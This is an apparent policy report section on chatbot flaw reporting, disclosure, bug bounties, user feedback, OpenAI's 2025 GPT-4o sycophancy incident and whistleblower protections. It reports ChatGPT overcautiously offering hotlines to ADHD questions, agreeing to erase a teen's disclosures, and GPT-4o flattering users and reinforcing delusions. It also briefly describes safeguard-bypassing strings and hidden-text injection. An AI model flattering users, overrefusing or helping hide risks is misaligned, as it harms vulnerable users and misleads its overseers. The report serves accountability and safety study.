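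OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed that ChatGPT displayed more hotlines to under-18s during the period. Both claims could be true, because the total would rise if more teenagers raised the subject or if ChatGPT offered hotlines where they weren't needed. The institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder, none of which called for one. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing how often ChatGPT offers a hotline when a user needs one, and only OpenAI has the conversations. The institute asked OpenAI to share such data and its internal safety results with independent researchers.

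Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The funding evidently didn't soften the verdict in this case. Timing is a more practical problem, since the institute published on 7 October, just as OpenAI began rolling out the updated GPT-6 Sol.

### Where to report a flaw

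A flaw report is an outsider's structured notice to a developer that a model behaves in a harmful or unintended way. It gives more detail than a user can by pressing the thumbs-down button. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 channels for such reports, including forms run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. It also defines four terms that reporters and companies often confuse.

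| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour that allows a system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | A chatbot sometimes helps a child to hide an illness |
| Incident | A real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation | A child goes untreated because of the chatbot's help |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the language of safety engineers | The chatbot will delete its record of a child's symptoms |
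| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident, in the language of security specialists | Hidden text on a web page makes the chatbot reveal a user's chats |

"Flaw" is the broadest term and covers the other three. Whether a problem is called a hazard or a vulnerability depends mostly on the profession of the person describing it, but the distinction can determine whether a channel accepts a report. Google's bounty programme, for instance, accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

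Longpre and colleagues found three basic problems with reporting. Channels are hard to find, and many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had any. The channels are also incompatible, since each requires different information and uses its own categories. The form used by MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Finally, organisations that receive a report rarely pass it on, so a researcher who finds a fault in five chatbots may have to fill in five forms. Only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports, which could deter researchers worried about losing their accounts.

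FLARE-AI is a proposed reporting form, free to use, that can send one report to many recipients. It doesn't store reports, and a researcher can download the finished report without sending it to anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, security bodies and the operators of incident databases helped develop it, and several of these organisations have agreed to receive reports through it. It is not designed for the incident reports that companies must file with governments.

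### One report, from discovery to repair

A finding from the ChatGPT for Teens test shows how the form would work. A tester posing as a 13-year-old described hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Under OpenAI's rules for users under 18, the model shouldn't help them hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher reproduced the behaviour in 9 of 20 new chats and decided to report it.

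FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and the researcher answers no because no real child was involved. The second is whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. An abusive adult with the child's phone could erase a disclosure, so the researcher answers yes, and the form adds questions about misuse. The last is about child sexual abuse material. If the researcher answered yes, the form would stop the report and direct them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

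The researcher then identifies the product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. The researcher would also give the account's age and memory settings, the steps to reproduce the behaviour and the result of 9 in 20. The form displays the company's relevant policies so that the researcher can point to the rule that ChatGPT broke. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can fill up to 30. At the end, the form lists suggested recipients, and the researcher might choose OpenAI and a public incident database.

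OpenAI then decides what to do. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that a company should track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix creates no new problem. OpenAI could train the model on better examples, which would probably make the behaviour rarer but might not eliminate it. It could also change the memory software so that a teenager's crisis disclosure can't be deleted in this way. That would be more reliable than retraining if the software could recognise such disclosures, but it would give the teenager less control over private information.

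Confirming the repair takes more work than finding the fault. If the researcher repeats the test in 20 new chats and the behaviour never appears, its true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. The researcher would need about 300 chats without the behaviour to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. The researcher may also never learn what OpenAI changed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

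### What carries over from software security

Software companies have decades of experience handling fault reports from outsiders. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the fault, often 90 days, before publishing. If the fault affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can notify them all. Much of this process also suits chatbots, including private notice, a named contact, a deadline and public credit for the finder.

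But a software fault usually produces the same result each time, and a patch removes it. A chatbot's fault may appear in one conversation in 50, and further training may only reduce it to one in 500. If no complete fix exists after 90 days, publication could give attackers a method that still works. Waiting indefinitely would let the company keep a fault secret by failing to fix it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kind of fault and its measured rate on time, but hold back the exact prompts for longer.

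People also disagree more about what counts as a fault in a chatbot than in other software. Software that leaks passwords is clearly faulty, but OpenAI defends letting teenagers leave Study Hours. In 2024 Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI that would address this. Developers would describe in an extended model card what a model should and shouldn't do, and an independent panel would settle disputes about whether a reported behaviour counts as a flaw.

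The Allen Institute for AI tried something similar that August with its open model OLMo, at the hacker conference DEF CON. The 495 participants looked for behaviour that the model's documentation should have disclosed. A panel from the institute decided whether to change the documentation, and paid participants who had shown that it needed changing. The exercise avoided the problem of patching because the remedy was an accurate warning, but the institute still judged its own model.

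Many models can share a fault, partly because developers use similar data and training methods. In 2023 researchers used openly available models to find strings of odd-looking text that bypassed the models' safeguards. The same strings worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. If a researcher reports such a fault to only one company, users of the other companies' models remain exposed. FLARE-AI's routing would help, but it would also give more people the details before anyone had a fix. Companies also can't recall open models that people have already downloaded.

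### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. In March 2024 Longpre and more than 20 co-authors proposed one for AI, and over 350 people signed an open letter supporting it. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed ordinary rules of responsible disclosure, and the technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. Since companies can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or companies could at least explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal.

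OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic, Google and Meta also offered some legal protection at the time, mainly for security research. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, which left researchers whose findings may embarrass them with little assurance of protection. Fewer companies promised not to suspend researchers' accounts. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

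Companies have some reason to be cautious about promising to protect researchers, because a person asking for help with a pathogen can claim to be one, and a broad promise might prevent a company from stopping a real attacker quickly. This objection is stronger against a promise not to suspend accounts than against a promise not to sue, since a company that has only promised not to sue can still suspend a suspicious account first and review the evidence afterwards. The objection also applies much less to tests of how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager.

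In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed combining safe harbours with a standard flaw report and a shared system for sending it to every affected company. FLARE-AI provides a version of the report and the system, but each company has to make its own promise not to sue or ban researchers.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report faults. The programmes below show what leading companies have offered for different kinds of finding.

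| Programme | What it paid for | Highest advertised reward | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, from 2023 | Security faults, such as exposed user data | $100,000 since 2025 | Jailbreaks and harmful answers |
| Anthropic safety bounty, 2024 | New universal jailbreaks on subjects such as weapons and hacking | $15,000 | Most ordinary harmful answers |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2025 | One prompt that got past the safeguards on all ten test questions | $25,000 | Harms unrelated to biology and chemistry |
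| Google AI bounty, 2025 | Attacks that make a product leak data or take harmful actions | $30,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks and harmful content |

A researcher who found that ChatGPT had nearly stopped recommending hotlines to depressed teenagers would probably have earned nothing from any of these bounties. When OpenAI opened its security bounty, it said that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is largely true, and it would be hard to set a fair price for finding a change in how often a chatbot recommends a hotline. But bounties direct skilled people towards faults that earn money, so companies may hear much more about jailbreaks than about gradual harm to ordinary users.

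A bounty can also keep a finding out of public view. OpenAI required participants in its biology bounty programme to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and results. It was sensible to keep a working method of getting weapons advice secret, but the agreement also left the public dependent on OpenAI to disclose whether anyone had found one.

### Public incident databases

Researchers who want a public record can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which has collected reports of harm since 2020. AIAAIC, a project based in Britain, keeps a similar collection, and the OECD's monitor gathers incidents largely from news stories. AVID focuses on weaknesses in AI systems, including ones that have not yet harmed anyone. These databases can show, with dates and sources, that a type of harm has happened before, which weakens a company's claim that nobody could have foreseen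 it.

Incident databases can't show how often a harm occurs, because they have no count of the conversations that went well and most harm is never reported to them. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. A fault that affected one in a million of them each week would produce about 1,000 weekly cases, and a database might record one or two that reached the news. ChatGPT may also have more entries than a smaller rival because it has more users and gets more attention from journalists, even if the rival is more dangerous.

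An entry also doesn't establish that a chatbot caused the harm it describes. News reports often rely on an injured person's account or a lawsuit, and the company may dispute the claim without releasing the conversation. Separate articles about one event can look like several incidents unless an editor combines them. Companies seldom announce repairs to individual faults, so a reader usually can't tell from the database whether the chatbot still behaves the same way.

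## Do users' ratings and complaints change how a chatbot is built?

Most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot press a thumbs-down button, complain online or stop using the product, and never write a flaw report or submit a case to a database. Companies use these reactions, but not always with good results. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a new role in training and released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. It withdrew that version within days, after users complained.

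### How reactions reach the company

| Route | What the company can learn | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user liked one reply | Harm that the user notices later or never |
| Choice between two replies | Which version of a model people prefer | Faults that both replies share |
| Report button | That a user thinks a reply broke a rule | Harmful replies that the user welcomed |
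| Support request | What happened, in the user's own words | People who don't expect an answer |
| Public outcry | Faults that many people notice at once | Faults that affect a few people who keep quiet |
| Usage statistics | Whether people return, switch models or leave | Their reasons |

Companies can collect usage statistics without users submitting anything. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a "router", a program that sends each request to one of several models. OpenAI trains the router partly on when users switch models and which replies they prefer, so a user who switches models is giving feedback, probably without knowing it.

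OpenAI's privacy settings let users keep their chats out of training, but if a user rates a reply, the company may still train on the whole conversation. Someone who presses thumbs-down at the end of a long talk about their marriage may therefore be letting OpenAI train on all of it.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. A model first learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it then writes replies to a prompt, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

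The replies a model writes in training are new, so no user has rated them. A common solution is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate them. When users choose between two replies, A and B, the usual formula for the probability that a user prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the scores the reward model gives the replies. If 70 per cent of users prefer A, its score must be about 0.85 higher than B's. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

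Suppose a user plans to quit their job and open a candle shop, expects one in five passers-by to buy something, and asks a chatbot whether the plan is sound. The chatbot could reply that the estimate is far too high and the shop would probably lose money, or it could call the plan excellent and praise the user's courage. The scores below for these two replies are invented.

| | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
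|---|---|---|
| Main signal (accuracy, safety and so on) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Predicted share of thumbs up | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Total if ratings count for 70% | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once ratings count for more than 62.5 per cent of the total. But a much lower weight can be enough if the main signal barely distinguishes the two replies. Suppose both give the correct warning, but one adds that the user has a rare gift for business. If the main signal gives the plain reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.78, and the predicted ratings stay the same, the flattering reply scores higher once ratings count for more than about 6 per cent. Training repeats such choices over many replies, so even a small advantage can lead the chatbot to flatter users regularly.

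Ratings can also miss harm that appears later. A user rates a reply within seconds, but a shop opened on a chatbot's bad advice may take a year to fail. Some users may never connect the reply with the harm. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who developed delusions, which can happen when a chatbot affirms grandiose or paranoid ideas. Someone who believes such an idea is unlikely to rate a reply badly for confirming it.

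Companies can also use people's preferences to test a model rather than train it. In 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context to help it recognise risk in sensitive conversations. It then tested whether people liked ordinary replies less when the model had these summaries, and found no meaningful preference. Because these preferences weren't used to train the model, the test carried less risk of teaching it to flatter users.

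### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

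The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing answers over honest ones. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples online over the weekend. In one, ChatGPT praised someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. On Sunday Sam Altman conceded that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

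OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. It didn't publish an experiment separating the ratings' effect from the other changes', so the ratings are a likely contributor but not an established sole cause.

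Before release, the results of automated evaluations of the model's behaviour had looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discourages it. The company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

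OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the unease of a few testers. It went with the numbers and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call". Its evidence seems to have been weak because users' immediate approval counted twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault.

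Outsiders had almost nothing to read about the update and discovered the fault by using the product. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't actively announce it, the release notes contained little about the changes, and the company wrote system cards only for big launches.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was longer. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had found the first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a system failure.

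In the second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to stop one. Until then, its safety tests had blocked launches mostly over direct harm by malicious users. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It committed to blocking a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.

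Outsiders can partly check these promises against the company's later cards. OpenAI now publishes a card even for a routine update, which is an improvement. Its commitment to block launches is harder to assess. In August 2026 it released the updated Sol despite the model's worse score on self-harm, citing its trials with real users. That looks uncomfortably like its choice in 2025, although the evidence was much better this time because OpenAI counted bad replies in the trials instead of asking whether people liked them. One worse score on a deliberately hard test also needn't stop a launch. Without the figures from the trials, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI weighed them properly against the test score.

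### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o within days but kept the model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested that GPT-5 was cold. Some had written fiction with GPT-4o or relied on it for company, and a few described the loss as a bereavement. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

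In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though with ChatGPT's audience that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands signed petitions and campaigned under the slogan "keep4o". OpenAI removed the model as planned, saying it had used their earlier feedback to make its newer models warmer.

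By then other people were blaming GPT-4o for delusions and suicides, some of them in lawsuits against OpenAI. In Transluce's later simulated conversations, GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania far more often than the newest models did, which gave the critics some support. The same trait may have comforted one user and harmed another. The protesters were still the best source on what the model had done for them, and their attachment did not prove harm. But they couldn't speak for people who had fared worse with it, some of whom were dead, and counting complaints on each side would not have told OpenAI what to do.

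The protesters did have a good case about how OpenAI removed the model. Someone who depends on a chatbot emotionally may need longer than two weeks to adjust, and OpenAI had encouraged people to expect more time. In 2025 it also restored the model only for paying users, although free users could have been just as attached to it.

### Measuring the errors that users flag

Companies can also turn complaints into tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has a section on the model's performance in cases flagged by users, as do the company's September and October cards. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details and has the new model answer. Another model with web access then checks the reply for mistakes.

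In the August update, Sol's rate of factual errors on flagged conversations was roughly 60 per cent lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, and Luna's was roughly 30 per cent lower. As with its under-18 tests, OpenAI warned against reading these results as error rates in ordinary use.

Another reason for caution is that the flagged cases may include some of GPT-5.5 Instant's own mistakes. If so, the test puts that model at a disadvantage, because it includes questions chosen for its failures and none chosen for Sol's. A second set of prompts, which OpenAI selected from fact-heavy conversations whether or not a user had complained, offers a partial check. The improvements there were about the same, at 60 per cent for Sol and 30 per cent for Luna, so the gains probably don't come mainly from how OpenAI picked the cases.

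OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra added a measure of whether the model repeated the specific error a user had flagged, separate from whether it made any error. This comes close to what a person who complained would want to know. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the flagged error. The 7 October card for the updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna used the same heading, so readers can follow the topic, if not the exact scores, across several releases.

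These tests include only errors that someone noticed. A user who gets a plausible but wrong drug dose may have no reason to flag it, and such unnoticed mistakes are probably more dangerous than obvious ones. The section also measures only factual errors, such as wrong dates that users flag. The cards have no matching section for complaints that ChatGPT encouraged a user's paranoia.

### The October 2025 update on sensitive conversations

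OpenAI tests for paranoia and emotional dependence, but it and its advisers define the test cases. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the 15 August version.

On a new test of emotional reliance, the share of replies that kept to OpenAI's policy rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent. On another, covering delusions, psychosis and mania, it rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent. Scores for replies to users who expressed an intention to harm themselves rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent. However, the model's accuracy on a set of about 4,000 short factual questions fell from 46 to 44 per cent.

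The starting scores were so low partly because OpenAI chose cases that its models handled badly, as it did in its later cards. It didn't have either of the two new tests when it launched the August version, and ran them on that version afterwards. OpenAI had admitted in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, so people in distress used ChatGPT for several more months before its test for emotional reliance existed.

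A model graded the replies in the addendum. A companion post gave two other measures of the change in mental health conversations, and the improvements appear smaller on both.

| Measure | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test cases, graded by a model | GPT-5, August version | About 90% |
| OpenAI's estimate for real conversations | GPT-5 before the update | 65% |
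| Experts' judgement of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |

According to The Decoder, the experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and the improvement over GPT-4o ranged from 39 to 52 per cent depending on the subject. Clinicians may have been stricter than the automated grader, but they were also comparing GPT-5 with a different model, so the three figures don't directly contradict each other. Still, a reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate the improvement. The estimate for real conversations is the most relevant to users but the hardest for outsiders to check.

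OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be around 560,000 people. The company cautioned that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect, so the true number could be quite different. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms.

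It is unclear how much users' complaints influenced this update. OpenAI credited the experts, but after the GPT-4o episode it had said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use would become a larger part of its safety work.

### Asking the public in advance

Users rate and complain about a model after a company has built it, but the company can also ask people beforehand how the model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The resulting list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own "constitution", the principles it used to train Claude. Researchers trained a small model on each list. The two models were about equally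 capable, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but it didn't turn the model trained on the public's rules into a product. The participants wrote the rules, but the researchers decided which statements to merge or drop, and the company decided what to adopt.

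OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation of similar size with a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies according to the Spec.

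The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure probably refers to pairs of replies, in which case random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. The model had also been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

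OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Separately, a model searched for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, including that people wanted ChatGPT to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read responses from millions of people.

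OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final say, and they adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected some on grounds of principle or practicality. They had a sound reason not to just count votes, because they considered risks that a person ranking single replies wouldn't see, such as that a permissive rule on political content might allow targeted persuasion on a large scale. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants afterward whether the final wording reflected what they meant, and it acknowledges that a partly automated process may not look legitimate to the public. It published the participants' responses, so outsiders can at least look for views it set aside.

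Both exercises let the public influence the rules but not decide them. Neither company promised to accept a result it disliked, though OpenAI still says it revises the Spec partly in response to public feedback. A group of 1,000 people can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot, and OpenAI's participants also had to read English, which excluded many people on whom its models may be least well tested.

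### Is a user who reports harm owed an answer?

A company with more than a billion weekly users can't reply to every thumbs-down, and few people expect it to. A parent who reports that a chatbot helped a child hide an eating disorder has a stronger claim to a reply. The parent has described a risk to other children, may have shared a painful private conversation with the company, and needs to know whether the child can safely use the product again.

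The law gives users limited help. In the European Union and Britain, they can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, which it must normally provide within a month. The copy should include their conversations, but the company doesn't have to explain what went wrong or what it has changed. Reports of serious harm under the EU's Code of Practice go to the AI Office, not to the person who complained. Other industries have stricter rules. A British bank must generally give a customer a final response to a complaint within eight weeks, and a customer who is still dissatisfied can go to a free ombudsman.

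Companies have some fair objections to a similar rule for chatbots. People will send false or confused reports. The chatbot's reply may have had little to do with the harm, and a lawyer could later use a sympathetic letter as an admission of fault. A detailed account of a fix might help someone bypass it. Even so, a company could confirm that a person has read the report, say whether staff could reproduce the behaviour, and later say whether they changed anything.

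The number of users doesn't make this impossible either. If ChatGPT users sent 1,200 reports of serious harm a week, about one for every million users, and each report took two hours, the work would occupy about 60 people full-time. The real number could be much higher, and sorting serious reports from the rest would take more staff, but the cost seems manageable for a company of OpenAI's size. A small developer might need simpler rules.

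OpenAI's test on flagged errors shows it can already check whether a new model repeats a mistake a user reported. The company first removes identifying details from those conversations, which protects users' privacy but may leave it unable to tell them the result. When users file a report, OpenAI could ask whether they want to hear back, and keep a contact address only for those who say yes.

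## What comes out through employees and the courts?

Lawsuits and employees can both bring out safety assessments that a company chose not to publish. A company that ignores a user's complaint may have to hand over internal documents if the user sues, but a lawsuit usually starts only after someone has come to harm. Employees can reveal what the company left out of its public reports, though they may lose their jobs for speaking.

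### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at risk. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI backed down and released most former employees from the promise. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat may still have kept some people quiet while it lasted, but nobody can tell what those who signed would otherwise have said.

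In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If that failed, they wanted to be able to go public without punishment. Legislators later adopted parts of this list, but left out the independent organisation.

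### Whom the law protects now

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers and from using contracts to prevent those reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects two groups differently. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

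| What the person reports | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violation of SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The institute finds the definition of a covered employee ambiguous. It clearly includes a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but it may not include an engineer who maintains the servers and notices that someone has switched off a monitor. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators removed that protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes much of the law's weakness to such late amendments. Excluding contractors matters particularly for safety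 testing because companies hire outsiders to do much of their red teaming.

The act also limits who can receive a protected report. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or private evaluators.

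The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform the company's directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning. However, a safety team may be so small that its managers can guess who wrote an anonymous report.

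An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the act does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts long, expensive litigation over what an employee can win. An employee who would give up shares worth millions might reasonably want to know what they could recover before reporting.

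Because SB 53 deals with catastrophes, it does little for staff who worry about how a chatbot treats its users. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety, and that OpenAI denied these had anything to do with her departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but even if hers is, SB 53 would probably not cover her objections. California's older whistleblower law might, but only if she had reasonable cause to think the plan was illegal and had reported it to the authorities or to someone in the company able to deal with it.

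Congress has not filled these gaps. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety even if no law had been broken, and would prevent companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to widen the protections under discussion. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

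European law goes further in one respect. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they sometimes protect a person who goes public. The person must usually have first reported the breach to an authority that did not take adequate action, or have good reason to believe that the breach poses an imminent danger to the public.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

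At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and that Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 1 October, reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

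OpenAI's first statement on the dismissal of three safety researchers alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not name the organisation involved (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). None of these statements described a specific violation.

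The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation |
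| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

METR is named only in Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him. METR declined to comment to NPR, and OpenAI did not link the firings to METR in its comments to Forlini.

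Later reports said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at another organisation, Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs. Disappearing messages would make OpenAI suspicious, but they also remove a record that could help prove the suspicion or clear the researchers. Many people use the setting routinely, so it is weak evidence of a leak.

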